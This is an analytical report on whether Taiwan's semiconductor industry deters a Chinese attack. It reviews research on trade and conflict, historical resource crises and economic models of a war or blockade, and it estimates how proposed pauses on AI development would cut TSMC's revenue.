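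Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The “Peace Dividend” of International Trade*, have a better way to separate the effect of trade on conflict from the effect of good relations on trade. They studied conflicts between 1962 and 2014, when long-range jets and dedicated cargo planes made air freight much cheaper. This helped trade far more between countries whose sea route was much longer than their air route. Lithuania is about 14,000 kilometres from Iraq by sea but less than 3,000 by air, whereas Germany and Norway already had a short sea route. Governments did not choose these distances, so the extra trade that followed was not a result of good relations.

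Doubling trade between two countries cut their risk of military conflict by roughly 30%, according to *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War*, an article published by the Washington think tank CSIS and co-written by one of the study's four authors. The study found the same effect when it examined the 1985 opening of Soviet airspace, which shortened flights between Western Europe and East Asia. The risk fell most in East and Southeast Asia, and China had one of the largest reductions. This is good evidence that trade helps cause peace, but the estimate is an average over ordinary goods and ordinary pairs of countries, and few of those pairs included a country that claimed all of the other's territory.

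Ito's results suggest that the average overstates how much trade protects Taiwan. Between two democracies, doubling trade lowered the chance of a dispute in a given year by at most 0.05 percentage points, which is roughly a tenth of the average risk because disputes are rare. Ito's coefficients imply that the effect is about three-quarters smaller between a democracy and an authoritarian state, such as Taiwan and China. Ito's explanation is that voters and companies can punish an elected government for ruining valuable trade, while the Chinese Communist Party does not have to win elections.

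Ito also measured how much of each country's output went into the other's exports, as Taiwanese chips go into electronics assembled in China. These supply-chain links reduced disputes too, and they kept more of their effect between a democracy and an authoritarian state, losing only about 40% of it. The chip trade might therefore restrain China more than the same value of trade in finished goods would.

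These studies mainly concern events much smaller than an invasion. Of the 1,178 disputes in Ito's data, only 90 were wars, defined as conflicts with at least 1,000 military deaths. Most of the others were shows of force or limited uses of it. *Investing in the Peace*, a study of financial as well as trade ties, argues that the fear of losing business may occasionally deter a minor contest but typically fails to prevent military disputes. Economic ties help, it argues, because a government can show that it is serious by accepting an economic loss, without having to send troops.

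Fear of losing trade may also be weaker than it once was. *Come Sail Your Ships Around Me* (2026) examines one of the worst wartime disruptions to shipping in decades and finds that the affected trade recovered within months because shipping companies adapted. Chips are a partial exception, because rerouting ships cannot replace the output of a fab that has stopped working.

Datasets do not record the wars that trade prevented, because a peaceful year between two trading partners looks the same whether trade deterred an attack or nobody was planning one. Researchers can detect deterrence only by comparing many pairs of countries, and no other pair closely resembles China and Taiwan. A 30% reduction in the average risk therefore cannot be used to estimate how much safer chips make Taiwan.

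### Whether leaders expect the trade to last

Dale Copeland's trade expectations theory tries to explain why some countries have attacked when they depended heavily on trade. Leaders have a reason to keep the peace if they expect to go on buying what their country needs, but if they expect to lose access, they may decide to fight before the shortage weakens the country. Greater dependence strengthens this reason to fight. Expectations are hard to measure, so Copeland relied mainly on case studies of 40 conflicts among major powers, which makes the theory harder to test than the statistical claims.

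Japan in 1941 is the standard example of a trade cutoff pushing a dependent country toward war. Japan bought most of its oil from the United States, which stopped selling it that summer after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina. Japan's navy had perhaps two years of fuel left. In December, Japan attacked Pearl Harbor and set out to capture the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia. Dependence on American oil had given Japan a reason for caution while the supply continued, but the cutoff gave it a reason to act before its fuel ran out.

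In the model's terms, L, China's economic loss from a war, does not include trade that China expects to lose anyway. If China's leaders expected American export controls to become stricter, the controls would therefore weaken the self-harm route even before they took full effect. Likewise, a promise of future sales could deter China even if China bought few advanced chips today, provided that Beijing believed the promise.

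### Whether the supply network deters China

Pham and Scholten argue that China could not use TSMC's plants the way Japan could use the oil it captured, and that this matters more than the volume of trade. An invader can pump oil or farm land without the previous owner's help, but a captured fab would still depend on its foreign suppliers, some of which depend on other suppliers. ASML's lithography machines, for example, need light sources from Trumpf and optics from Zeiss, both German companies.

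Pham and Scholten therefore prefer the term "silicon testudo" to "silicon shield", after the formation in which Roman soldiers interlocked their shields. They argue that TSMC's reliance on foreign suppliers makes conquest self-defeating, and that invasion would become more attractive if TSMC could make leading-edge chips from Taiwanese inputs alone, since China could then seize the plants and run them.

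The academic study behind their essay is Pham and Scholten's *Complex global value chains and economic interdependence* (2026). They examine which of all international crises escalated, comparing ordinary trade with trade in global value chains, where several countries each carry out part of the production. They conclude that value chains on the whole promote peace, because an invader cannot capture inputs that come from elsewhere. They illustrate the argument with a case study of semiconductors.

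The study uses qualitative comparative analysis, which sorts cases by whether they meet certain conditions and identifies combinations of conditions that occur with a particular outcome. This method produces no estimate comparable to the 30% reduction that Feng and colleagues found. The results can also depend on where researchers draw the line between high and low dependence. Because the study begins with crises, it cannot show whether value chains prevent them. Ito's finding on supply chains, reached by a different method, gives the study's result some support.

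The network makes the fabs less worth capturing, but it does not remove the motive to deny their chips to others, since idle fabs would achieve that. Pham and Scholten also accept that the network deters a full-scale invasion better than it deters a blockade or other pressure short of war. They think it could still help in those cases if the suppliers' governments made clear in advance which Chinese actions they would retaliate against.

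### Cotton, oil and gas

The statistical studies compare countries that might fight each other, but intervention depends on an outside country. Three cases show what outside countries have done when a war threatened goods they needed.

When the American Civil War began in 1861, the Confederacy expected Britain to take its side because it needed cotton. The South grew about three-quarters of the world's supply, according to a commentary in the online magazine Ketagalan Media (2026), and British mills bought most of their cotton from the South. Confederate leaders encouraged planters to hold back exports to put pressure on Britain. But British manufacturers had built up large stocks, and when these ran down, the manufacturers turned to India and Egypt. The change was slow and expensive. Mills closed across Lancashire, and hundreds of thousands of people came to depend on relief.

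Britain still did not fight. In the autumn of 1862, when the cotton shortage was severe, its cabinet considered offering to mediate and decided against it. Intervention would have risked war with the Union, which regarded the South as its own territory, and the Emancipation Proclamation soon made it politically harder to side with a slaveholding government. Chips would be harder to replace than cotton, since a new fab takes years rather than a season. But Britain's restraint shows that a government can accept severe damage to a major industry rather than fight a great power.

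Kuwait, the model for Addison's argument, had more success finding a protector. When Iraq invaded in August 1990, Kuwait produced only about 3% of the world's oil, but the two countries together held about a fifth of known reserves, and Washington feared that Saudi Arabia would be next. The occupation and the United Nations embargo on Iraq removed more than four million barrels a day from the market, roughly 7% of world output, and the price of oil doubled within about two months. By the end of the year, Saudi Arabia and other producers had replaced most of the lost supply, so the world could manage without Kuwait's oil.

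No treaty obliged the United States to defend Kuwait, but in January 1991 it led a coalition that drove Iraq out in six weeks. The case shows that an American president may go to war for a small country with a valuable resource. However, Iraq had also annexed a member of the United Nations and had a large army on the Saudi border, so oil was not the only reason.

Kuwait is a poor example of deterrence because Iraq was not deterred. Saddam Hussein owed Kuwait billions of dollars, accused it of driving down the oil price by producing too much, and wanted its oilfields. A week before the invasion, the American ambassador told him that Washington took no position on his border dispute with Kuwait. The oil helped attract both the invader and the rescuers, but Saddam had little reason to expect a rescue. In the model, r, the chance of American intervention that the attacker expected, was low even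 though the true chance was high.

A rescue would also do less for Taiwan's chip industry than one did for Kuwait's oil. Retreating Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 wells, yet Kuwait's production recovered within about two years. Damaged fabs might be repaired in about the same time, but only if their engineers were still there and foreign suppliers were willing to help.

Ukraine is the most recent of the three cases and the least like Taiwan, because the gas that Europe needed came from Russia and only crossed Ukraine by pipeline. Before 2022, Ukrainian officials argued that these pipelines protected the country, since Russia would not endanger its own exports and Europe would not tolerate a threat to its supply. Russia provided about 45% of the European Union's gas imports in 2021.

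Russia had spent years building gas pipelines that bypassed Ukraine. Nord Stream ran under the Baltic Sea to Germany, and TurkStream ran under the Black Sea to Turkey. The amount of gas crossing Ukraine fell from more than 100 billion cubic metres a year around 2000 to about 40 billion in 2021. But transit had not prevented an attack even when Russia relied on it more. In 2014, when roughly half of Russia's gas exports to Europe still crossed Ukraine, Russia seized Crimea and backed an armed revolt in the east.

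After the full-scale invasion in February 2022, European governments sent Ukraine weapons and money and imposed sanctions on Russia, but did not send troops to fight. They bought liquefied gas from elsewhere, much of it American, and used less gas. Russia found other buyers for much of its oil. Pham and Scholten describe the disruption to Russia's energy exports as manageable and conclude that the volume of trade was not enough to prevent the war. Russian gas even continued to flow through Ukraine until the transit contract expired at the end of 2024. The self-harm route depends on an attack ending the trade, but much of this trade survived nearly three years of war.

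How much outsiders depended on a supplier is a poor guide to whether they fought. The United States went to war over Kuwait although it could replace Kuwait's oil within months, while Britain stayed out of the American Civil War although it could not quickly replace the South's cotton. The opponent's strength fits the record better. Iraq was much weaker than the coalition, whereas Britain would have had to fight the Union in North America and European governments would have had to fight a nuclear-armed Russia. Three cases cannot establish a rule, and American leaders might value chips more than their predecessors valued oil. But China's military strength is much closer to Russia's than to Iraq's, so Kuwait is weak evidence that the United States would fight for Taiwan.

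### Taiwan's earlier crises

The United States protected Taiwan long before it needed the island's chips. When the Korean War began in June 1950, President Harry Truman sent the Seventh Fleet into the Taiwan Strait to prevent a Communist invasion. Taiwan then exported mainly sugar and rice, so it was close to the poor farming island that Sacks imagined.

In September 1954 China began shelling Kinmen, islands held by Taiwan's government just off the mainland coast. The United States and Taiwan signed a defence treaty that December. Chinese forces captured the island of Yijiangshan in January 1955, and Congress then authorised President Dwight Eisenhower to use force to defend Taiwan. In August 1958 China bombarded Kinmen again. American warships escorted supply convoys most of the way to the islands, and the United States gave Taiwan's air force advanced air-to-air missiles. American officials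 considered using nuclear weapons in both crises. China lacked the ships to invade Taiwan itself and did not try to.

The crisis of 1995–96 is a closer precedent for today, because the defence treaty had lapsed by then. China held exercises and fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan in 1995, after President Lee Teng-hui visited the United States. The launches that Addison cited were the second round. Taiwan was already a large producer of computers and components, and its companies had invested heavily on the mainland. TSMC was growing, but its manufacturing processes still lagged behind those of the leading American and Japanese chipmakers, so the United States could not have been protecting a near-monopoly on leading-edge chips when it sent its carriers.

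These crises count against the strongest version of the intervention route, in which chips are the main reason for the United States to defend Taiwan. The United States wanted to contain communism in the 1950s and to show in 1996 that it would not accept the use of force in the region. Such reasons would remain if demand for chips fell. However, acting on them has become more dangerous. In 1996 the Chinese navy could not seriously threaten an American carrier group, but China has since built missiles, submarines and a surface fleet that could.

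## Economic models of a war or blockade

A war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost the world about a tenth of a year's output, according to the best-known economic model. Much of that loss comes from the shortage of chips, but probably little of it from the shortage of AI accelerators, because the model uses trade data from before the AI boom. Only about a fifth of the loss would fall on China, so the world total is a poor measure of how much the cost of a war deters Beijing.

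### Bloomberg's five scenarios

In February 2026 Bloomberg Economics published estimates for five paths Taiwan Strait relations could take over the next five years: a Chinese invasion that draws in the United States, a blockade, heightened tensions, no change, and a lasting peace. It considered heightened tensions the most likely. It rated war unlikely and a blockade less likely still, according to Asia Business Daily's *If War Breaks Out, Korea's Economy Could Shrink 23%*.

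War would cost about $10.6 trillion in the first year, or 9.6% of world output, which is more than the pandemic or the financial crisis of 2007–09. Bloomberg published an earlier version of this estimate in January 2024. The table gives the first-year loss of output in both versions.

| | War (2024 version) | War (2026 version) | Blockade (2024 version) | Blockade (2026 version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
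| World | 10.2% | 9.6% | 5% | 5.3% |
| Taiwan | 40% | 40% | 12.2% | 12.5% |
| China | 16.7% | 11% | 8.9% | 8.9% |
| United States | 6.7% | 6.6% | 3.3% | 3.2% |

Bloomberg assumed Taiwan's 40% loss in a war, based on other modern conflicts, rather than calculating it. It also assumed that the fighting would stay in the Asia-Pacific, that neither power would strike the other's homeland and that nobody would use nuclear weapons. Bloomberg considered a war of a few months plausible but counted a full year of losses to keep the scenarios comparable. It did the same for the blockade, although it expected one to end much sooner.

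Bloomberg's largest revision was to its estimate of China's loss in a war, which fell by about a third, while its estimate of the American loss hardly changed. In the 2026 version, Bloomberg assumes that China would stop exporting chips and keep them for its own factories. This probably explains much of the change, though Bloomberg also changed how it modelled trade. China makes about a third of the world's older types of chip. If the new assumption is right, China has already reduced the economic harm it would do to itself in a war, and that harm is a weaker deterrent than the 2024 figures implied.

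### How missing chips turn into lost output

Bloomberg's calculation starts with the industries that buy chips directly: electronics, electrical equipment, machinery, motor vehicles and other transport equipment. Together they produce 5.3% of the world's output, worth almost $6 trillion a year. The model estimates how many chips these industries would lose, cuts their production to match, and then traces the damage to their suppliers, such as steelmakers that lose orders when a car factory stops.

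Losing Taiwan would remove 62% of the world's capacity for cutting-edge logic chips and 31% for less advanced ones. The older estimate for cutting-edge chips was 92%. In a blockade, the model therefore cuts production of smartphones and other advanced electronics by 60%, and production of cars and home electronics by 30%. In a war, China's export ban and disruption to shipping would worsen the shortage, so the cuts outside China rise to 75% and 65%. Chinese factories would run about 30% short of chips. The 2024 version used cuts of 85% and 62% in a war because it also assumed that most of South Korea's chips would be unavailable.

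These estimates depend on the assumption that production falls in line with the supply of chips. *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025) explains why a conventional equilibrium model could badly underestimate the damage. In such a model, a shortage raises the price of a chip until supply meets demand. Since a basic chip may cost a few cents, even a huge price rise adds little to the cost of a car, and the model predicts a small loss. In practice, the factory can't finish the car without the chip, so production stops. During the shortage of 2021, output of passenger vehicles fell by around 13% in Europe and nearly 20% in Germany, according to Rhodium Group's *The Global Economic Disruptions from a Taiwan Conflict*.

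Bloomberg's assumption could also overstate the loss. Companies short of chips would put those they had into their most valuable products, as carmakers did in 2021, so a 30% shortage might reduce the value of output by less than 30%. Stockpiles would help for a while, but they are harder to build for chips than for oil. Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026), written while war had closed the Strait of Hormuz, points out that a company that changes its chip supplier must also change its software and have the product certified again. Bloomberg puts the world's loss in a war above 15% if manufacturers could not work around the missing parts and every industry that uses chips shut down.

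Other estimates differ widely. The Institute for Economics and Peace, a research organisation that publishes through Vision of Humanity, estimates that a blockade would cost the world 2.8% of its output, about half of Bloomberg's figure. It expects China to lose about 7% and Taiwan nearly 40%. A confidential study that the consulting firm McKinsey prepared for the American chip industry found that losing Taiwan's chips would by itself reduce American output by 11% and Chinese output by 16%, as Mickle reported in *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored* (2026). That American loss is more than three times what Bloomberg expects from a blockade. In all these estimates, China loses a larger share of its output than the United States.

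### Chips, sanctions, shipping and markets

In Bloomberg's 2024 estimate, missing chips were the largest source of loss for the world and for each of the main countries. Neither that estimate nor the 2026 one includes a full breakdown. The only published split of the 2026 estimate seems to be for South Korea, whose 23% loss consists of 15.5 points from chips, 6 from trade and 1.5 from finance. Asia Business Daily describes these figures as losses by industry, but they add up to the whole loss and match the three channels in Bloomberg's model. Chips therefore account for about two-thirds of South Korea's loss, though the share may be lower in countries that make fewer electronics.

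The blockade scenario puts a rough upper limit on the damage from losing Taiwan's own chips. The world loses all of them in a blockade, and the total loss is 5.3%, including the effects of some tariffs and market turmoil. Losing Taiwan's chips can therefore explain at most a little over half of the 9.6% loss in a war. The rest comes from chips made elsewhere, sanctions, shipping and finance. A war between the world's two largest economies would cause most of that remaining damage even if Taiwan made no chips.

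Removing the chip shortage would also reduce the total loss by less than the shortage's apparent share, because Bloomberg counts only the larger loss when two causes affect the same industry. If an industry would lose 60% of its output for lack of chips and 40% for lack of export customers, Bloomberg counts 60%, since a factory that has already stopped can't lose the same sales again. Without the chip shortage, the industry would still lose 40%, so the improvement is only 20 percentage points.

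For sanctions, Bloomberg assumes that trade between the United States and China stops completely in a war and that American allies put 50% tariffs on Chinese goods. In a blockade, it assumes tariffs of 50% for the United States and 25% for its allies. A 2023 study by the Atlantic Council and Rhodium Group considered sanctions separately and estimated that full G7 sanctions would put $3 trillion in trade and financial flows at risk, as Magnier reported in the *South China Morning Post*. Because that sum measures flows at risk, it can't simply replace the sanctions part of Bloomberg's estimate.

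Disruption to shipping through the Taiwan Strait would probably do less economic damage than the usual figures suggest. More than a fifth of the world's seaborne trade, worth $2.45 trillion, passed through the strait in 2022, but most of the ships carrying it could sail east of Taiwan instead. In the economics chapter of *If China Attacks Taiwan* (Glaser, Greitens and colleagues, 2025), Logan Wright and Charlie Vest of Rhodium Group calculate that this detour would add only a little to fuel costs. The Chinese ports along the strait handle about 5% of China's seaborne cargo. Losses would be large only if fighting closed major ports in China, Japan and South Korea, as Bloomberg assumes in its war scenario.

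CSIS's *Scared Strait* predicts that financial markets would react to a conflict before damage appeared in the rest of the economy, and that their reaction would far exceed the effect of financial sanctions, at least at first. Bloomberg models this reaction as a jump in the VIX, an index of how much investors expect American share prices to swing. For a war, it uses a jump about as large as the one after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, which seems mild for a war between the United States and China.

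Rhodium Group's 2022 study independently estimated how much economic activity a blockade of Taiwan would put at risk. It assumed that industries using TSMC's chips would lose revenue in proportion to the share of their chips that came from the company, which put $1.6 trillion a year at risk. Halting Taiwan's other trade would affect $565 billion more, and a shortage of trade finance would affect at least $270 billion of China's trade. Chip-using industries account for about two-thirds of the total. These figures are not estimates of lost output, and they leave out the effects of sanctions and military escalation.

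### What would remain if AI demand fell

None of these studies reports a separate loss for AI accelerators. Bloomberg's model includes them in the electronics industry, whose size comes from trade data for 2022, when AI companies bought far fewer chips than they do now. McKinsey's client commissioned its study that same year. The 2024 version of Bloomberg's model used 2018 data and estimated a slightly higher global loss than the 2026 version, even though spending on AI rose sharply between the two.

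The trillions of dollars in these estimates therefore come mainly from phones, computers, cars and machinery. If a pause cut demand for AI accelerators back to its 2022 level, nearly all of the modelled loss would remain. AI now accounts for a large share of chip sales, but the loss would shrink by much less than that share because the lack of a cheap chip can stop the production of an expensive car.

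But a war would probably cost more today than the models suggest, and a pause would remove some of the difference. Bloomberg warns that a war could crash a stock market heavily dependent on optimism about AI and end the boom in data-centre construction, but it does not estimate either loss. TSMC's ten largest customers were worth $14 trillion in February 2026, whereas its twenty largest were worth about $7.4 trillion two years earlier. Not all of that increase is due to AI, and a fall in share prices is not the same as a fall in output, but American investors and companies clearly have more to lose than they did.

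The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that a war would almost certainly cost more if the world came to depend on Taiwan for AI as well as chips, and that allies would then be more likely to defend the island. It offers no model, but the same reasoning implies that a pause would make a war less costly and allies less likely to intervene. Because export controls limit China's access to advanced AI chips, a pause would mainly reduce what the United States stands to lose. Falling AI demand should therefore weaken the threat of allied intervention, and China's motive to deny chips to the United States, more than it weakens the deterrent effect of the damage a war would do to China's own economy.

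### Whose losses deter Beijing

Bloomberg's 2024 report concluded that a $10 trillion cost gives every side a strong incentive to avoid a crisis, but the total alone doesn't show this. China's economy produces about $20 trillion a year, so an 11% loss would be a little over $2 trillion, or about a fifth of the world's loss. The other four-fifths would deter China only if those losses led other countries to fight, impose sanctions or credibly threaten to do so.

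Those losses could also discourage other countries from acting. *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability*, a 2023 RAND study, predicts a global depression if the world loses Taiwan's chips, but does not estimate its size. It warns that the prospect might weaken American and allied resolve, because giving in to China could be the quickest way to restore the supply. By Bloomberg's estimates, escalation from a blockade to a war would add more to America's first-year economic loss than to China's. The American loss would rise from 3.2% to 6.6% of output, and China's from 8.9% to 11%.

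China's own loss depends partly on how other countries respond. Bloomberg's 2024 report called it a key assumption that Washington would persuade its allies to join severe sanctions. If they refused, China would keep many of its export customers. But RAND's study points out that China would still suffer economically even if it secured all the chips it needed, because a depression elsewhere would leave fewer people able to buy Chinese goods.

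Wright and Vest doubt that economic losses of any size would stop a Chinese leadership that had already decided on a major war. They think losses matter much more in a limited conflict, where Beijing wants to send a political signal and has less to gain. Exports make up about 20% of China's economy, and growth depends on them more than it did five years ago because the property market has collapsed and domestic demand is weak. A long confrontation would put those exports at risk, so China would have good reason to end it quickly.

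A short blockade could avoid most of these costs. Taiwan generates nearly half its electricity from natural gas and reportedly stores less than two weeks' supply. Electronics manufacturers elsewhere hold enough chips for several weeks, and McKinsey's study found that many large American technology companies could operate for several months. Taiwan might therefore have to make concessions before the rest of the world ran short of chips. Wright and Vest expect the world to absorb a brief interruption much as it absorbs a typhoon, with too little damage to provoke sanctions. Heightened tensions, which Bloomberg considers the most likely scenario, would cost China only 0.6% of its output and the world 0.2%.

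## How much of the demand for Taiwan's chips comes from frontier AI

AI probably accounts for 20% to 40% of TSMC's revenue in 2026. A worldwide halt to making AI chips would remove nearly all of that revenue. A cap on the largest training runs might remove about 5% in its first year, or almost nothing if other buyers took the spare chips. Even a full halt would leave TSMC with about as much revenue as in 2025, much of it from chips that hardly anyone else can make.

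### What TSMC reports

TSMC divides its revenue by type of product, which it calls a platform, and by manufacturing process. It took in $46.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a Chinese-language transcript of its October earnings call (张, *台积电法说会*). The table compares that quarter with 2025, using figures from TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). The shares by process cover only wafer revenue.

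| | 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **By platform** | | |
| High-performance computing | 58% | 68% |
| Smartphones | 29% | 21% |
| Internet-connected devices | 5% | 4% |
| Cars | 5% | 4% |
| Consumer electronics and other | 3% | 3% |
| **By process** | | |
| 2 nanometres | 0% | 8% |
| 3 nanometres | 24% | 33% |
| 5 nanometres | 36% | 28% |
| 7 nanometres | 14% | 10% |
| Older processes | 26% | 21% |

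High-performance computing is a much wider category than AI, though commentators often treat the two as the same. 3DTested's *TSMC posts record quarter results* calls the category broad and somewhat ambiguous, since it starts with entry-level PC processors. It also includes chips for ordinary servers and network equipment.

TSMC gave a narrower figure in January 2026, saying that AI accelerators made up a "high-teens percent" of its 2025 revenue. That is about $22 billion out of $122 billion, or a little under a third of its revenue from high-performance computing. A year earlier, the company had defined accelerators as graphics processors and custom chips for AI in data centres, plus the controllers for their high-bandwidth memory. This definition leaves out the general-purpose processors (CPUs) and network chips that AI data centres also need, so AI's true share is higher.

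The breakdown by process doesn't isolate AI either. Nvidia's Blackwell and AMD's MI300 accelerators fall into the five-nanometre category, according to heise online's *TSMC achieves record revenue and doesn't believe in a bursting AI bubble*, but so do many other chips. In July 2026 TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told analysts on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* that CPUs, graphics processors and custom AI chips all use the same kind of leading-edge processes, and that TSMC was working with customers to divide the wafers among them.

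TSMC has not said how much revenue it expects from accelerators in 2026, but its other figures allow a rough estimate. In January it forecast that accelerator revenue would grow by a mid-to-high-fifties percentage a year, on average, between 2024 and 2029. At 57% growth, accelerators would bring in about $35 billion in 2026, or 20% of TSMC's expected total revenue of roughly $176 billion. This estimate is probably too low. In July Wei would not give analysts a new number but called growth "stronger than what we said before", and in October he thought the forecast might be conservative, according to EconoTimes' *TSMC Projects 58% Fourth-Quarter Revenue Growth as Expansion Weighs on Margins* (2026).

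For a high estimate, suppose AI accounts for all of this year's growth in high-performance computing. If that platform keeps its 68% share of TSMC's revenue in the fourth quarter, it will bring in about $117 billion in 2026, $46 billion more than in 2025. Adding that increase to the $22 billion from accelerators in 2025 gives $68 billion, or 39% of TSMC's 2026 revenue. This total would include the extra CPUs and network chips for AI data centres. The true figure could be higher if sales of PC chips fell.

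The AI boom has added to TSMC's other business without displacing it. Smartphones fell from 30% of revenue in the third quarter of 2025 to 21% a year later, but they brought in almost the same amount, about $9.8 billion.

### Taiwan's exports and growth

Taiwan's statistics agency forecast in November that the economy would grow 13.28% in 2026, its fastest rate since 1978, and 6.51% in 2027. It expects goods exports of $938.6 billion this year and credits much of the growth to the AI data centres that large cloud companies are building, according to EconoTimes' *Taiwan Raises 2026 Real GDP Forecast to 13.28% on AI Demand* (2026). Among the risks to growth, the agency lists limits on AI infrastructure, such as wider American export controls on AI and local opposition to new data centres, but not limits on AI models.

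Exports in October alone came to $96.76 billion, 58.9% more than a year earlier (EconoTimes, *Taiwan’s October Exports Set Record at US$96.76 Billion as Tech Shipments Surge*, 2026). According to the finance ministry's breakdown, information, communication and audiovisual products made up 49% of the total and integrated circuits 32% (何, *AI需求帶動科技產品出口 台灣10月貿易總額創歷史新高*, 2026, in Chinese). Together they account for about 90% of the increase since October 2025. The larger category includes AI servers, but also laptops and network equipment, and the ministry's headline figures do not separate them.

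The United States bought 34% of Taiwan's exports in October and 31.7% over the first ten months of the year, its highest share in 36 years. China and Hong Kong bought 23.8% over the same ten months, their lowest share in 27 years. Exports to Southeast Asia grew fastest, by 83.8% in a year. Some of those goods probably go to American data centres after further assembly, which would mean the American share of exports understates American demand.

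Export values exaggerate how much Taiwan earns from AI. AI servers contain memory and other parts that Taiwan imports. In October, imports grew 75.1%, even faster than exports, and the trade surplus was $27.9 billion, less than a third of exports. The finance ministry also attributed August's record exports partly to higher electronics prices, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's August exports hit record high on AI-related demand* (2026).

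The Stimson Center estimates that the whole semiconductor industry, AI and non-AI, makes up roughly 20% of Taiwan's economy, not counting companies that assemble servers. EconoTimes' *TIER Raises Taiwan's 2026 GDP Estimate to 12.34% on AI Demand* (2026) reports the Taiwan Institute of Economic Research's finding that this year's gains are concentrated among AI-related suppliers. A pause would therefore hit a fairly small group of companies very hard. If exports of the two main technology categories fell back to their October 2025 level, Taiwan's total exports would drop by a third.

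### How AI companies use their chips

A cap on training would affect only some of the accelerators that AI companies buy. The best public estimate of how one company divides its computing comes from Epoch AI, a research institute. In October 2025 it estimated that OpenAI had spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, with roughly $5 billion going to research and development and $2 billion to inference. The final training runs of OpenAI's released models probably cost less than $1 billion. Most of the rest of the $5 billion went on experiments, smaller test runs and unreleased models.

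OpenAI does not represent the whole market, because an unusually large part of its work is developing new models. Google and Meta also use accelerators to rank search results and choose advertisements, and thousands of smaller companies rent them to run models trained by others. Inference has probably grown as a share of the total since 2024. TSMC told analysts in October that the spread of AI agents, which use far more computation per task than chatbots, was driving demand.

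Developers also have an economic reason not to split their computing very unevenly between training models and running them. They can often get the same quality of answer by training a model for longer or by letting it compute for longer on each question. In 2024 Epoch AI argued that a developer free to shift computing between the two should therefore devote roughly similar amounts to each.

The calculation below assumes that the largest training runs take 10% of the world's AI computing, other research and development takes 30%, and inference and other uses take 60%. No company or institute has published such a split for the whole market, so these are guesses informed by the OpenAI figures. If they are right, developing new models accounts for 8% to 16% of TSMC's revenue, and not all of those models are at the frontier.

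Training and inference are also becoming harder to separate. Developers now train models partly by having them attempt millions of problems and rewarding the successes. Generating those attempts is the same computation as answering a user, and it runs on the same chips. Neither TSMC nor an inspector could tell from an accelerator alone whether it would be used for training or inference.

### Three pause designs, worked for 2026

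This original calculation compares the $176 billion in sales that TSMC now expects for 2026 with what it would have sold if each of three measures had taken effect worldwide at the start of the year, with no stockpiling beforehand. It assumes that AI accounts for 20%, 30% or 40% of the expected revenue, which is $35 billion, $53 billion or $70 billion.

The calculation must also include accelerators already in use, because companies could repurpose them instead of buying more. TSMC's accelerator revenue was about $22 billion in 2025 and $13 billion in 2024. It more than tripled in 2024, so it was at most about $4 billion in 2023. The three years total about $39 billion, and earlier sales were small enough to ignore.

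The middle case assumes that a cap on the largest training runs would stop all of them and free 10% of AI computing. Without the cap, the world would have had $92 billion of accelerators by the end of 2026, made up of $39 billion of older ones and $53 billion of new ones. With the cap, it could do without 10% of them, so companies would order $9 billion less, equal to 5% of TSMC's revenue. The loss would be smaller in later years, at about 3%, because companies can reassign their old training chips only once.

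In the low case, developers shrink half of their large runs to fit under the cap, which frees only 5% of AI computing. In the high case, the cap is combined with restrictions on research, like those in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, and all development of new models stops. That would free 40% of AI computing and cost TSMC $44 billion.

Under a **freeze on total AI compute**, companies could buy accelerators only to replace old ones. If they replaced them after three years, in 2026 they would buy as many as they did in 2023, worth $4 billion, and TSMC would lose the other $49 billion in sales. The low case assumes replacement after two years, which would leave $13 billion in sales. The high case assumes accelerators last five years or more, so there would be almost nothing to replace in 2026. If the freeze limited computing power rather than spending, replacement orders would fall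 further, because newer chips do more work for the same money.

**A halt to the production of AI chips** would end all of TSMC's AI revenue. The high case assumes that it would also end demand for the CPUs and network chips used in new AI data centres.

| Loss to TSMC in the first year | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on the largest training runs | $4 billion (2%) | $9 billion (5%) | $44 billion (25%) |
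| Freeze on total AI compute | $22 billion (13%) | $49 billion (28%) | $70 billion (40%) |
| Halt to AI chip production | $35 billion (20%) | $53 billion (30%) | $70 billion (40%) |

A compute freeze, which would still allow worn-out chips to be replaced, would at first cost TSMC almost as much as a production halt, because nearly all of today's orders add to the world's AI computing and very few are replacements. The difference would grow with time, as the large number of accelerators sold in 2025 and 2026 would need replacing around the end of the decade.

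### Who would take the freed capacity

At the moment, other buyers clearly want the chips that a pause would make available, but these loss estimates assume that nobody does. TSMC's factories ran at 96.6% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026, according to S&P Global (2026). Wei called the gap between demand and supply very big and said that a shortage of packaging capacity was limiting customers' growth. The statistics agency expected demand for AI equipment to keep exceeding supply in November.

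Under a training cap, chips no longer needed for training would most likely be bought for inference, since people are still finding new uses for existing models. If unmet demand for inference equals even a tenth of the accelerators in use, the middle-case loss of $9 billion disappears. A developer that no longer has to pay for training its next model would also have more money to spend on serving customers.

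A compute freeze or a production halt would limit inference too, so orders for other kinds of chip would have to replace the lost AI orders. TSMC already moves capacity between its seven-, five- and three-nanometre processes, and phone and PC makers use all of them. But TSMC warned in July and October that expensive components were hurting sales of consumer products. AI data centres have helped push up the price of memory, so a halt would probably make phones and computers cheaper and revive some of that demand.

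Spare capacity at TSMC would be unlikely to revive $50 billion of demand from other customers. TSMC's smartphone business brings in about $39 billion a year at its third-quarter rate, and its car business brings in about $7 billion. Phone makers would have to more than double their orders to replace the AI revenue in the middle case. Weapons makers need a secure supply of some advanced chips but buy them in small numbers. TSMC would more plausibly respond to spare capacity by cutting its prices and delaying new plants.

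### Whether investors would cancel data centres

Even a mild pause could cost TSMC a lot of revenue if it changed investors' expectations. Cloud companies are paying for data centres that will take years to earn back their cost, partly because they expect future models to do much more valuable work than today's. If a training cap convinced investors that those models were not coming, cloud companies might cancel projects that the cap did not forbid. At the extreme, they would stop expanding and only replace old chips. The cap would then cost TSMC about as much as a compute freeze, 28% of revenue in the middle case instead of 5%.

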